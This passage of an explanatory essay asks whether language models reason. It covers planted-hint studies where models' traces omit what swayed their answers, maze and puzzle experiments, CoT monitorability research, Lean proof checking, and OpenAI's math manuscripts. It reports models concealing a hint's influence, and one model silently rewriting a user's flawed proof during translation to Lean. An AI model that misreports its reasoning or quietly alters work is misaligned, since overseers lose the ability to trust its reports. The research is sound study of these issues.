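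The results also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each trace relied on the hint or only mentioned it. Young also tried searching the traces for key phrases and sending the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9% of the traces as faithful, compared with 97.3% for the phrase search and panel. Apparently most traces mentioned the professor, but many didn't show that the professor's opinion had changed the answer.

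It is also hard to tell whether the hint caused a model to change its answer. If a model is unsure, any change to the prompt might make it switch to another option. With four options, about a third of such switches would be to the hinted answer by chance. Some of the traces that Young counted as unfaithful may therefore have left out a hint that had no effect. Chance switching probably can't explain most of the results, since some models switched to the hinted answer in more than 40% of all trials, but it makes the exact percentages less certain.

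*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three small models, raises a more basic objection. According to its subtitle, a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Clara's page shows how this might be so. She took and needed every step on it, so the page seems incomplete rather than false as an account of how she did the subtraction. But it is misleading if we want to know whether she would have got 135 on her own, which is closer to what the hint experiments test.

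Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. A simple keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so the hint may be missing simply because short answers leave out most of the working.

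### Traces from the wrong maze

Other researchers have changed the trace itself instead of adding a hint to the question. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' traces short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task. So the same model's traces may resemble Ben's working on one task and Anna's on another.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained models on problems paired with traces from other problems. They had the models find paths through mazes because a computer can check every step of the working, which is nearly impossible with pages of ordinary English.

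Their correct traces came from a standard search procedure called A* (pronounced "A star"). For each square it might visit next, A* adds the number of steps taken to get there to the number it would still need if there were no walls. A square 5 steps from the start, with the goal 3 squares across and 4 up, scores 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. A* always continues from the square with the lowest score. Each trace listed the squares A* considered and their scores, and ended when A* reached the goal.

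The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. A model that saw only mazes and solutions found a correct path through 10.0% of new mazes of the same kind. A model that also saw the A* traces solved 79.9%, and nearly all its correct answers followed a valid trace. The researchers then shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the trace for a different maze. A model trained on these solved 83.3% of new mazes, although none of its traces were valid.

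The difference was much larger on cave-like mazes. With one set of training mazes, the model that learnt from correct traces solved 62.1% of the cave-like mazes, and the model that learnt from shuffled traces solved 95.4%.

The shuffled traces clearly helped, since the model did far worse without any traces. But they can't have helped by giving it information about the maze it was solving. Perhaps producing any text gives the network more rounds of calculation before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters. In a smaller experiment, shuffling only some of the training traces made a model worse, but shuffling all of them restored its accuracy.

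Even the model trained on correct traces had learnt the style of A* better than the procedure. A version of it solved only 16.2% of the hardest mazes, which needed longer traces than any in its training, and about half of those solutions followed an invalid trace. The validity test is strict, because one bad line among hundreds makes a trace invalid. A person who slips once in a long calculation and still gets the right answer would fail it too. The shuffled traces are better evidence that invalid traces can still be useful, because they were for the wrong mazes.

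These were small models trained on one task, and a model that has learnt from human writing may use its traces differently. But the researchers got largely similar results when they further trained an existing language model, Qwen3 8B, on the mazes. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a related experiment with question answering, in which models often gave correct answers after incorrect traces, and correct traces didn't guarantee correct answers. Training on incorrect traces worked better than training on correct ones.

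### Towers and river crossings

A trace might also look like reasoning on easy problems but not on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, you have to move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks take at least 31 moves and 8 take at least 255. The method is the same for any number of disks.

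In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on this puzzle and three others. Accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the tower with 5 disks but began to fail at about 8. Near the point of collapse, traces became shorter as the puzzles grew, although the models were well below their output limits. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities.

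*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the experiment for the models' failures. One objection was that the solutions were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, a 13-disk solution would need over 80,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. But an 8-disk solution needs only about 2,550. Lawsen admits that the models failed well before they reached this limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

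Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They almost always got it right, though there were too few trials for a firm conclusion. A model that can write the program can state the method but may still be bad at carrying it out, just as many people could explain column addition correctly and still make a mistake in a sum with 200 columns.

Small mistakes could explain much of the collapse. Imagine a solver who knows the method perfectly and gets each move right 99% of the time. The chance of getting every move right is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each move:

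5 disks: 0.99^31 = 73%

8 disks: 0.99^255 = 8%

10 disks: 0.99^1023 = 0.003%

On a graph this would look like a sudden loss of ability, but the solver is exactly as good at 10 disks as at 5. It would also explain why the models gained nothing from being told the method, but not why their traces got shorter or why they didn't notice and correct their mistakes. The failure to correct mistakes matters more if, as Pettit thinks, following a rule requires a readiness to catch your own mistakes.

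Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Lawsen's point about length with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at about 8 disks. This is evidence against length alone causing the failures, but small mistakes could still explain them, because one wrong move at any stage spoiled the solution. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and began to have trouble with only 4 disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

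Lawsen's strongest objection concerned another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs made up of an actor and their agent have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

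When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work, so the difficulty didn't depend only on the number of moves. Lawsen's objection doesn't explain every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

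All these tests used models from 2025, so they don't show where a model released in 2026 would fail. The researchers also didn't ask people to write out 255 moves without touching a disk, which would have been the fairest comparison.

### Changing words that shouldn't matter

A formal reasoner should give the same answer if you swap the apples in a problem for pears. Mirzadeh, who later worked on the puzzle study, and colleagues tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by putting new names and numbers into school arithmetic problems. The models of the time often did worse on the new versions, and much worse when a problem included an irrelevant remark.

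Those models are now old, but the weakness hasn't gone away. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish tasks that models plainly fail from tasks they do well on until someone makes a small change, such as reordering the information or rephrasing the question without changing its meaning. Many of the studies they cover tested earlier models, so the survey is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes than to how often current models make them.

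Critics often say that a system affected by such changes is only matching patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave the same everyday problems to people and to 46 language models. In one, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, but both people and models often said warmer. 79% of people answered correctly when the item on the table was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

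Overall, people were right 71% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. Two of the strongest models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, while many smaller models did worse than people and often made the same mistakes. Carelessness alone doesn't explain people's errors, because when a second group saw some problems twice, those who got a problem wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again. Some also defended their wrong answers.

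The researchers also looked inside 15 of the models. Some components responded to changes that should matter, such as replacing "north" with "south", and others to changes that shouldn't, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. Switching off the components that tracked irrelevant content made the models less like people, while switching off those that tracked the abstract relation had much less effect. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on patterns. The evidence about people is indirect, because the researchers switched off components only in the models, and similar mistakes can come from different mechanisms.

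Some of these mistakes may also be sensible habits of conversation. People don't usually mention a stove unless it matters, so a reader may assume that the soup is meant to be on it. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of habit with the word "if", comparing 313 people with 25 models in four languages. In one example, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, Paul hasn't mowed it, and the question is whether he got the €50.

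Suppose Mary says that Paul will get the money if he mows the lawn, and he doesn't mow it. Textbook logic doesn't settle whether he gets the money, because "if p then q" leaves q open when p is false. But people usually take Mary to mean that he gets it only if he mows the lawn, so they tend to answer no. They don't read every "if" this way. When Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, people assume the pizza is there either way. Some models kept to textbook logic, and others applied a single reading to every "if". More formal reasoning got a lower score on this test. Morosi and colleagues conclude that the models handle literal meaning accurately but miss what people add to it.

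People also misreport their reasons, like the children who used the shortcut for 18 + 24 − 24 before they could describe it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a case very like the hint experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

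### When a failure shows that there was no reasoning

People also make mistakes, are swayed by content and give false accounts of their reasons, so if these failures showed that a system can't reason, they would show that people can't either. To tell a system that isn't reasoning from one that reasons poorly, we need a failure that only the first would show.

One possible sign that a system isn't reasoning from its premises is that its answer stays the same when the premises change in ways that matter. Suppose you tell a system that if the lamp is on, current is flowing, and that the lamp is on. It concludes that current is flowing. If you then change the second premise to say that the lamp is off, current might still be flowing, but this no longer follows from the premises. If the system keeps giving the same answer whatever you put in place of the second premise, it isn't drawing the conclusion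 from the premises. If it changes its answer when it should, but sometimes also when you replace the lamp with a kettle in both premises, which doesn't affect what follows, it is reasoning imperfectly.

The traces from the shuffled-maze models don't describe the maze, so by this test they contain no reasoning about it. But the models solve four out of five new mazes, so their answers must depend on the maze. The network is working out a path in some way that the trace doesn't show. So neither an irrelevant trace nor a convincing one shows whether the model is reasoning.

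In the tower puzzle, models could make dozens of correct moves in a row, and each correct move depended on where the disks were. A wrong move after the first hundred is a poor reason to say that no reasoning went into them. The puzzles do show that these models were unreliable at long procedures and bad at noticing their mistakes.

Memorised answers are harder to detect, because a system trained on a problem may respond correctly to every change you think of. Asking for 69 + 57 exposes the child who has only memorised "125", but a model trained on millions of sums may have memorised that answer too. Puzzles with adjustable sizes help, since researchers can make new ones that are unlikely to appear in the training text.

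Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, take a more sceptical view. They focus mainly on reasoning from evidence to its most likely explanation, as when you see a wet lawn and suppose that it has rained. They say language models produce plausible explanations because they have learnt from text in which people explain things, and that the models don't check those explanations against the world. They explain traces in the same way. A model told to think step by step imitates how people set out their reasoning. This often comes with right answers because it did so in the training text, but in their view the model still isn't doing real deduction.

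The maze experiments support part of this, since those models learnt to write text that looks like a search procedure without reliably following the procedure. But training a system to predict text doesn't determine what procedure it learns. The clock network was also trained only to produce the right outputs, yet it developed a general method for modular addition. Many current models also get further training that rewards right answers rather than likely ones. Whether a model imitates a deduction or carries one out depends on what happens inside it, which we can't infer from the fact that it produces one word after another.

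Floridi and colleagues are more convincing about checking. A model that proposes rain as an explanation without checking whether someone left the sprinkler on has completed only part of the task. They acknowledge that other systems can supply the missing check, for example by giving the model access to evidence.

### How readable traces are now

An incomplete trace can still be useful. Clara's page is enough to show a teacher whether she can borrow, even though it doesn't help detect copying. Researchers call a trace monitorable if a reader can detect the behaviour they are looking for. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that traces can be very informative in this way even when they aren't strictly faithful. Young also cites Meek and colleagues, who found that a trace can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out something important.

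In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable traces give people an unusual chance to see how an AI system is approaching a task. On hard problems, a model may have to write down intermediate results to use them later, as the clerk needs his notes, so some of the real working should appear in the text. The researchers called this opportunity fragile because changes in how developers train models could make traces less informative.

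The maze experiments suggest one reason for caution about the argument from hard problems. They show that a model can benefit from writing text from which a reader can learn nothing about the problem, and that accuracy can rise as readability falls. Valmeekam and colleagues took one of the models trained on correct traces and trained it further, rewarding only correct solutions. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

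In September 2026 OpenAI said that the traces of its new model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. But a newer model did better on a narrower measure in Young's experiment, where DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged planted hints in 89.9% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the older DeepSeek R1.

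## What trust in machine reasoning depends on

Ross argued that no machine adds, but his argument does not imply that a machine will ever get a sum wrong. He even allows that machines may get our results more reliably than we do. Someone who accepts every step of the argument can therefore still let a calculator do her tax return, and she would learn nothing about the calculator's accuracy by rejecting the argument.

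### Whether machines must have blind spots

Schaengold predicted in Plough that every AI on a digital computer would have blind spots, because computers can't really do mathematics. A program that acts in the world has to store each situation as a number, and there will always be some numbers it can't store. In one example, US Marines in a training exercise got past an AI camera system by walking inside cardboard boxes.

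A finite memory can't have a separate state for every possible situation. A machine with ten on-off switches has 1,024 states, so it has to treat at least two of any 1,025 situations alike. But this causes a mistake only if the two situations call for different responses. A thermostat that switches the heating off above 20 degrees correctly treats 25 and 30 degrees alike.

Some tasks are also small enough to test completely, so a machine can lack understanding without having blind spots. An adder with eight columns can receive 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of numbers, and an engineer can try them all. If every answer that fits into eight columns is right, and a warning light comes on whenever the adder loses a carry, then the adder has no blind spots, although few people would say that it understands addition.

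The Marines most likely fooled the camera system because it had learnt to recognise people from pictures in which hardly anyone was inside a box. A shortage of numbers can't be the reason, because a picture of a moving box takes up no more memory than a picture of a Marine. Systems that learn from examples often have gaps like this, and Schaengold is probably right that people will keep finding new ones. But that is a generalisation from experience, and we can only find out how serious the gaps are by testing a system or examining how it works.

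### What 3,000 correct answers show

People can trust a system's answer because the system has a good record, because they know how it works, or because someone or something else has checked the answer.

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 sums at random and a machine gets them all right. If the machine's true error rate were 0.1%, it would get each sum right with a probability of 0.999, and the chance of a perfect score would be:

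0.999^3000 = 0.0497

If a machine answers 3,000 questions in a row correctly, statisticians would say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.1%. A machine with an error rate of 0.1% would have just under a 5% chance of such a run, and one with a higher error rate would be even less likely to achieve it. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million correct answers in a row.

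This calculation assumes that future sums will come from the same source as the test sums. If the tester used only numbers below 57, a machine that quadds would get all 3,000 right and then answer 5 to 68 + 57. Drawing from a wider range helps, but a machine that gets one sum in a million wrong would still pass the test 99.7% of the time. A low average error rate also gives little protection when somebody chooses the inputs to fool the machine, as the Marines did.

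It is also hard to say what counts as the same sum for a language model. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, imagine a model that answers 4 to 2 + 2 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it answers 5. Repeatedly asking the model for 2 + 2 on its own would not reveal the error. The example is far-fetched, but the text before a question does affect a model's answer, so a model that is reliable on short questions may not be reliable in long proofs.

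### Five wrong entries in a table

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed errors in his calculations with prime numbers and traced them to his computer's processor, an Intel Pentium. The Pentium divided one digit at a time, a little like a pupil doing long division. To choose each digit, it looked up the leading digits of the divisor and of the remaining amount in a table. Five entries in the table that should have been 2 were 0. Most divisions never used these entries, but 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 came out as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

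Intel estimated that the fault affected one in nine billion random divisions. A test of 3,000 random divisions would have had about a one in three million chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would have required 27 billion divisions. But a tester could have found it by comparing the table in the chip with a correct one, which would have meant checking only about a thousand entries.

Intel also said that a typical user would encounter the fault once in 27,000 years. IBM, which made a rival processor, said that a spreadsheet user could encounter it every 24 days. Their estimates for the same chip differed because they made different assumptions about which numbers people divide and how often.

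Knowing how a system works is useful only if that knowledge describes the actual system. The Pentium's method of division was sound, so someone who had studied only the method would have wrongly trusted the chip. Our knowledge of how language models work is still patchy. Researchers who studied carrying in Qwen3-4B could say which sums the model was most likely to get wrong, but nobody has a comparable account of how a large model writes a research-level proof.

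### How Lean checks a proof

Checking an answer doesn't require knowing how someone found it. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof against a fixed set of rules, regardless of whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

Lean treats a proof of "if p then q" as a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Suppose h is a proof of "if p then q" and k is a proof of p. Then h applied to k, written "h k", is a proof of q. Lean's kernel accepts this step after checking that k proves p. If k were a proof of q instead, the kernel would reject "h k", because h applies only to proofs of p. It therefore blocks the invalid inference from "if p then q" and q to p. The kernel checks every such step in the same way, however long the proof is.

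Trust in the kernel itself has to come from its record and from knowledge of how it works. It has a good record after extensive use by mathematicians, and it is short enough for experts to read. Users can also choose how cautious to be, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says in a remark quoted by Tanswell and Berg. Anyone still worried can run the proof through a second kernel written by other people.

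A person still has to judge whether the statement in Lean says what the mathematicians meant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that Lean does not flag a mistake here, because the result is "a theorem that is true and off target". Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator forgot to require that the two numbers be prime, the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Subtler mistakes are also easy to make. In Lean's arithmetic for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, 3 − 5 is 0, because that system has no negative numbers.

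Lean can also accept a different proof from the one a person wrote, if a model changes it during translation. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because when x is 0 the expression is 1 but the product is −1. When a user asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, the model replaced the factors with the correct ones, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The new proof was correct, but Lean's acceptance of it did not show whether the user's argument was valid.

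Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had settled a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by proving that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. The paper claims that one bound requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest result in Lean requires five, so Lean confirmed only a weaker claim.

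They don't say that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but readers can't rely on Lean's approval of the other proof to know that the paper's explanation is correct.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully. They say that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder in general than telling whether a given program will eventually stop, which no program can do in every case. But this limit applies to translating all possible texts, and doesn't prevent anyone from comparing a particular paper with its Lean version.

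### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of results from an unreleased model, which it described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 families.

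OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The calculation for 3,000 sums assumed that each answer is right or wrong independently of the rest, but these three papers were withdrawn because of the same error.

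Three withdrawals out of 722, about 0.4%, reflect only the errors that someone had found within a day, in papers that hardly anyone had read, so this figure isn't the model's error rate. The model's claims also deserve more trust if it usually reported finding no proof for the other 3,600 or so problems than if it produced thousands of bad proofs that somebody had to weed out. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

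Outsiders know little about how the model found the proofs. Leech and colleagues say that only ten come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Checking has gone further but is far from complete. OpenAI provided a Lean proof for every result in its smaller August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but for only about 42% of the main results in October. Infobae still gave that figure in late November. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the October release that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

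Human checking is slow. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven that seemed relevant to him. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs Lean hasn't checked, which are the majority.

Later in October OpenAI said that its model had also proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is published, other mathematicians can rely only on what the company and the committee say and on their own judgment of the model's record.

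### Proofs that nobody has grasped

Philosophers began to argue about computer-assisted proofs in the 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Their proof of this four-colour theorem relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko objected that "no mathematician has seen a proof" of the four-color theorem. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a person can go through it and grasp it as a whole. Nobody could do this with the computer's part, so Tymoczko thought mathematicians had filled a gap in the proof with an experiment. In his view, they knew the theorem from evidence, much as in science, and not by reason alone.

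Tanswell and Berg describe several replies. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered in 1980 that traditional proofs also depend on evidence that someone did the calculations correctly. Many accepted proofs aren't surveyable either. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, runs to thousands of pages by many people. Even mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains errors, though only ones that experts could easily fix.

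The American philosopher Tyler Burge went further in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), arguing that you can learn a theorem from a computer and still know it a priori, meaning that your justification doesn't rest on sense experience. A mathematician at line 50 of a proof relies on her memory of line 10. For Burge, memory only keeps the earlier result available to her and isn't part of her evidence for it. He thought reading a result on a screen can likewise make it available without being part of the evidence. He held that we are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, unless we have a reason to doubt it.

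That last condition makes it hard to apply Burge's view to language models. They write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and most people who use them know this, so a reader already has reason to doubt an unchecked proof from one. A Lean proof could remove that reason for doubt if it proves the right statement.

Tanswell and Berg argue that a language model's proofs can't give the kind of justification mathematicians want, however reliable the model becomes. They use the quus example to raise a doubt about the model's next output, not about what it means by "+". Any finite set of training examples fits many ways of continuing, so the model may have learnt one that differs from ours in cases nobody has tested.

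People also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such departures to be rare and easy to correct. Language models, by contrast, already behave strangely. This is a fair reason to be more careful with models than with colleagues, but it is based on how models have behaved, so it should weaken if they stop behaving strangely.

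Tanswell and Berg would say that even then we would have only a high probability. They compare the case with the Miller–Rabin test, a quick way to check whether a large number is prime. Each round uses a randomly chosen number, and a number that isn't prime passes a round at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 50 rounds is at most (1/4)^50, less than one in 10^30. This guarantee is also better than the one from 3,000 sums, because it holds even for a number picked to fool the test. Mathematicians still don't accept 50 passes as a proof.

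Mathematicians want more from a proof than a low risk of error. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggests that an expert should be able to become convinced by considering the steps alone. A language model's proof can meet this standard if an expert works through it, and Tanswell and Berg agree that, in principle, "a proof is a proof".

Their practical objection is that experts are bad at this kind of checking. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur", which describes an arrangement where a machine does the main work and a person watches for mistakes. Mathematicians often check a colleague's proof by asking whether the main idea could work, and they know where people tend to make mistakes. A model can go wrong in a routine line that no competent mathematician would get wrong, and its polished style makes the error harder to spot. The problem may get worse as models improve,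 because it is hard to stay alert for rare errors. Reactions to OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that they are also hard to read. According to Infobae, the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems.

Tanswell and Berg don't think Lean solves this, because a person still has to check the language model's translation. They are right if you want to know whether the written proof is correct, as the Navier–Stokes paper shows. But if you only want to know whether the theorem is true, you can read just the Lean statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the Lean proof, because the kernel checks the proof.

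But Lean can't make anyone understand the result. By searching all the arrangements with 16 clues, computers have also shown that a standard Sudoku puzzle needs at least 17 to have a unique solution. As Tanswell and Berg point out, the search doesn't explain why the number is 17. Someone who relies on it is in the same position as Wright's reasoner who takes a friend's word that a conclusion follows.

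### When written steps add to trust

If a model tells you that 16,777,217 isn't prime, and its trace includes the line 97 × 172,961 = 16,777,217, you can check the multiplication yourself. If it is right, the number isn't prime, whether the model worked out the factors, remembered them, or added the line to justify a guess.

Suppose the model says that another number is prime because it tried every possible factor and none worked. You would have to repeat the search to check this report, and the experiments with planted hints show that such reports can leave out what produced an answer. So the trace adds very little to the model's claim that the number is prime.

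Sometimes checking the steps isn't enough, because the reader wants to know what caused the decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the reason given in its trace is that the applicant's income is too low for the repayments. A clerk can check the income and the arithmetic. But if the applicant's postcode was the deciding factor, the model might refuse a richer neighbour and give some other plausible reason. The clerk's check shows that this refusal was defensible, but not how the model would treat the neighbour. The bank could test the postcode's effect by resubmitting the application with a different postcode and seeing whether the decision changes.

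Mathematicians have a similar question about where the ideas in the Navier–Stokes proof came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Lean can't settle the dispute, because it only checks whether a proof is correct.

### Questions that no program can check

Lean can confirm that the premises about the lamp imply that current is flowing, but it can't check whether the lamp is on. Most everyday reasoning depends on premises Lean can't check, and much of it isn't formal at all. When a doctor works out what is causing a fever, the symptoms support one explanation better than others without proving it.

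In some of these cases a good track record can replace a checker. Nobody can prove a forecast of rain in advance, but anyone can check it the next day, so a forecaster soon builds up a record. It takes far longer to find out whether pension advice was good. By then the model that gave it will be out of use, and its record on other questions may not carry over to pensions.

People can also ask a second model to check the first. This helps if the two make different mistakes, but models trained on much the same text may make the same ones. The second model can also be wrong about what it is checking, and the models that graded traces for Young often disagreed about which were faithful.

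A patient can test a model's advice by asking whether it would change if she were pregnant or already taking another drug. But a few questions are a small sample, and she may need a doctor to tell her which facts should change the advice.
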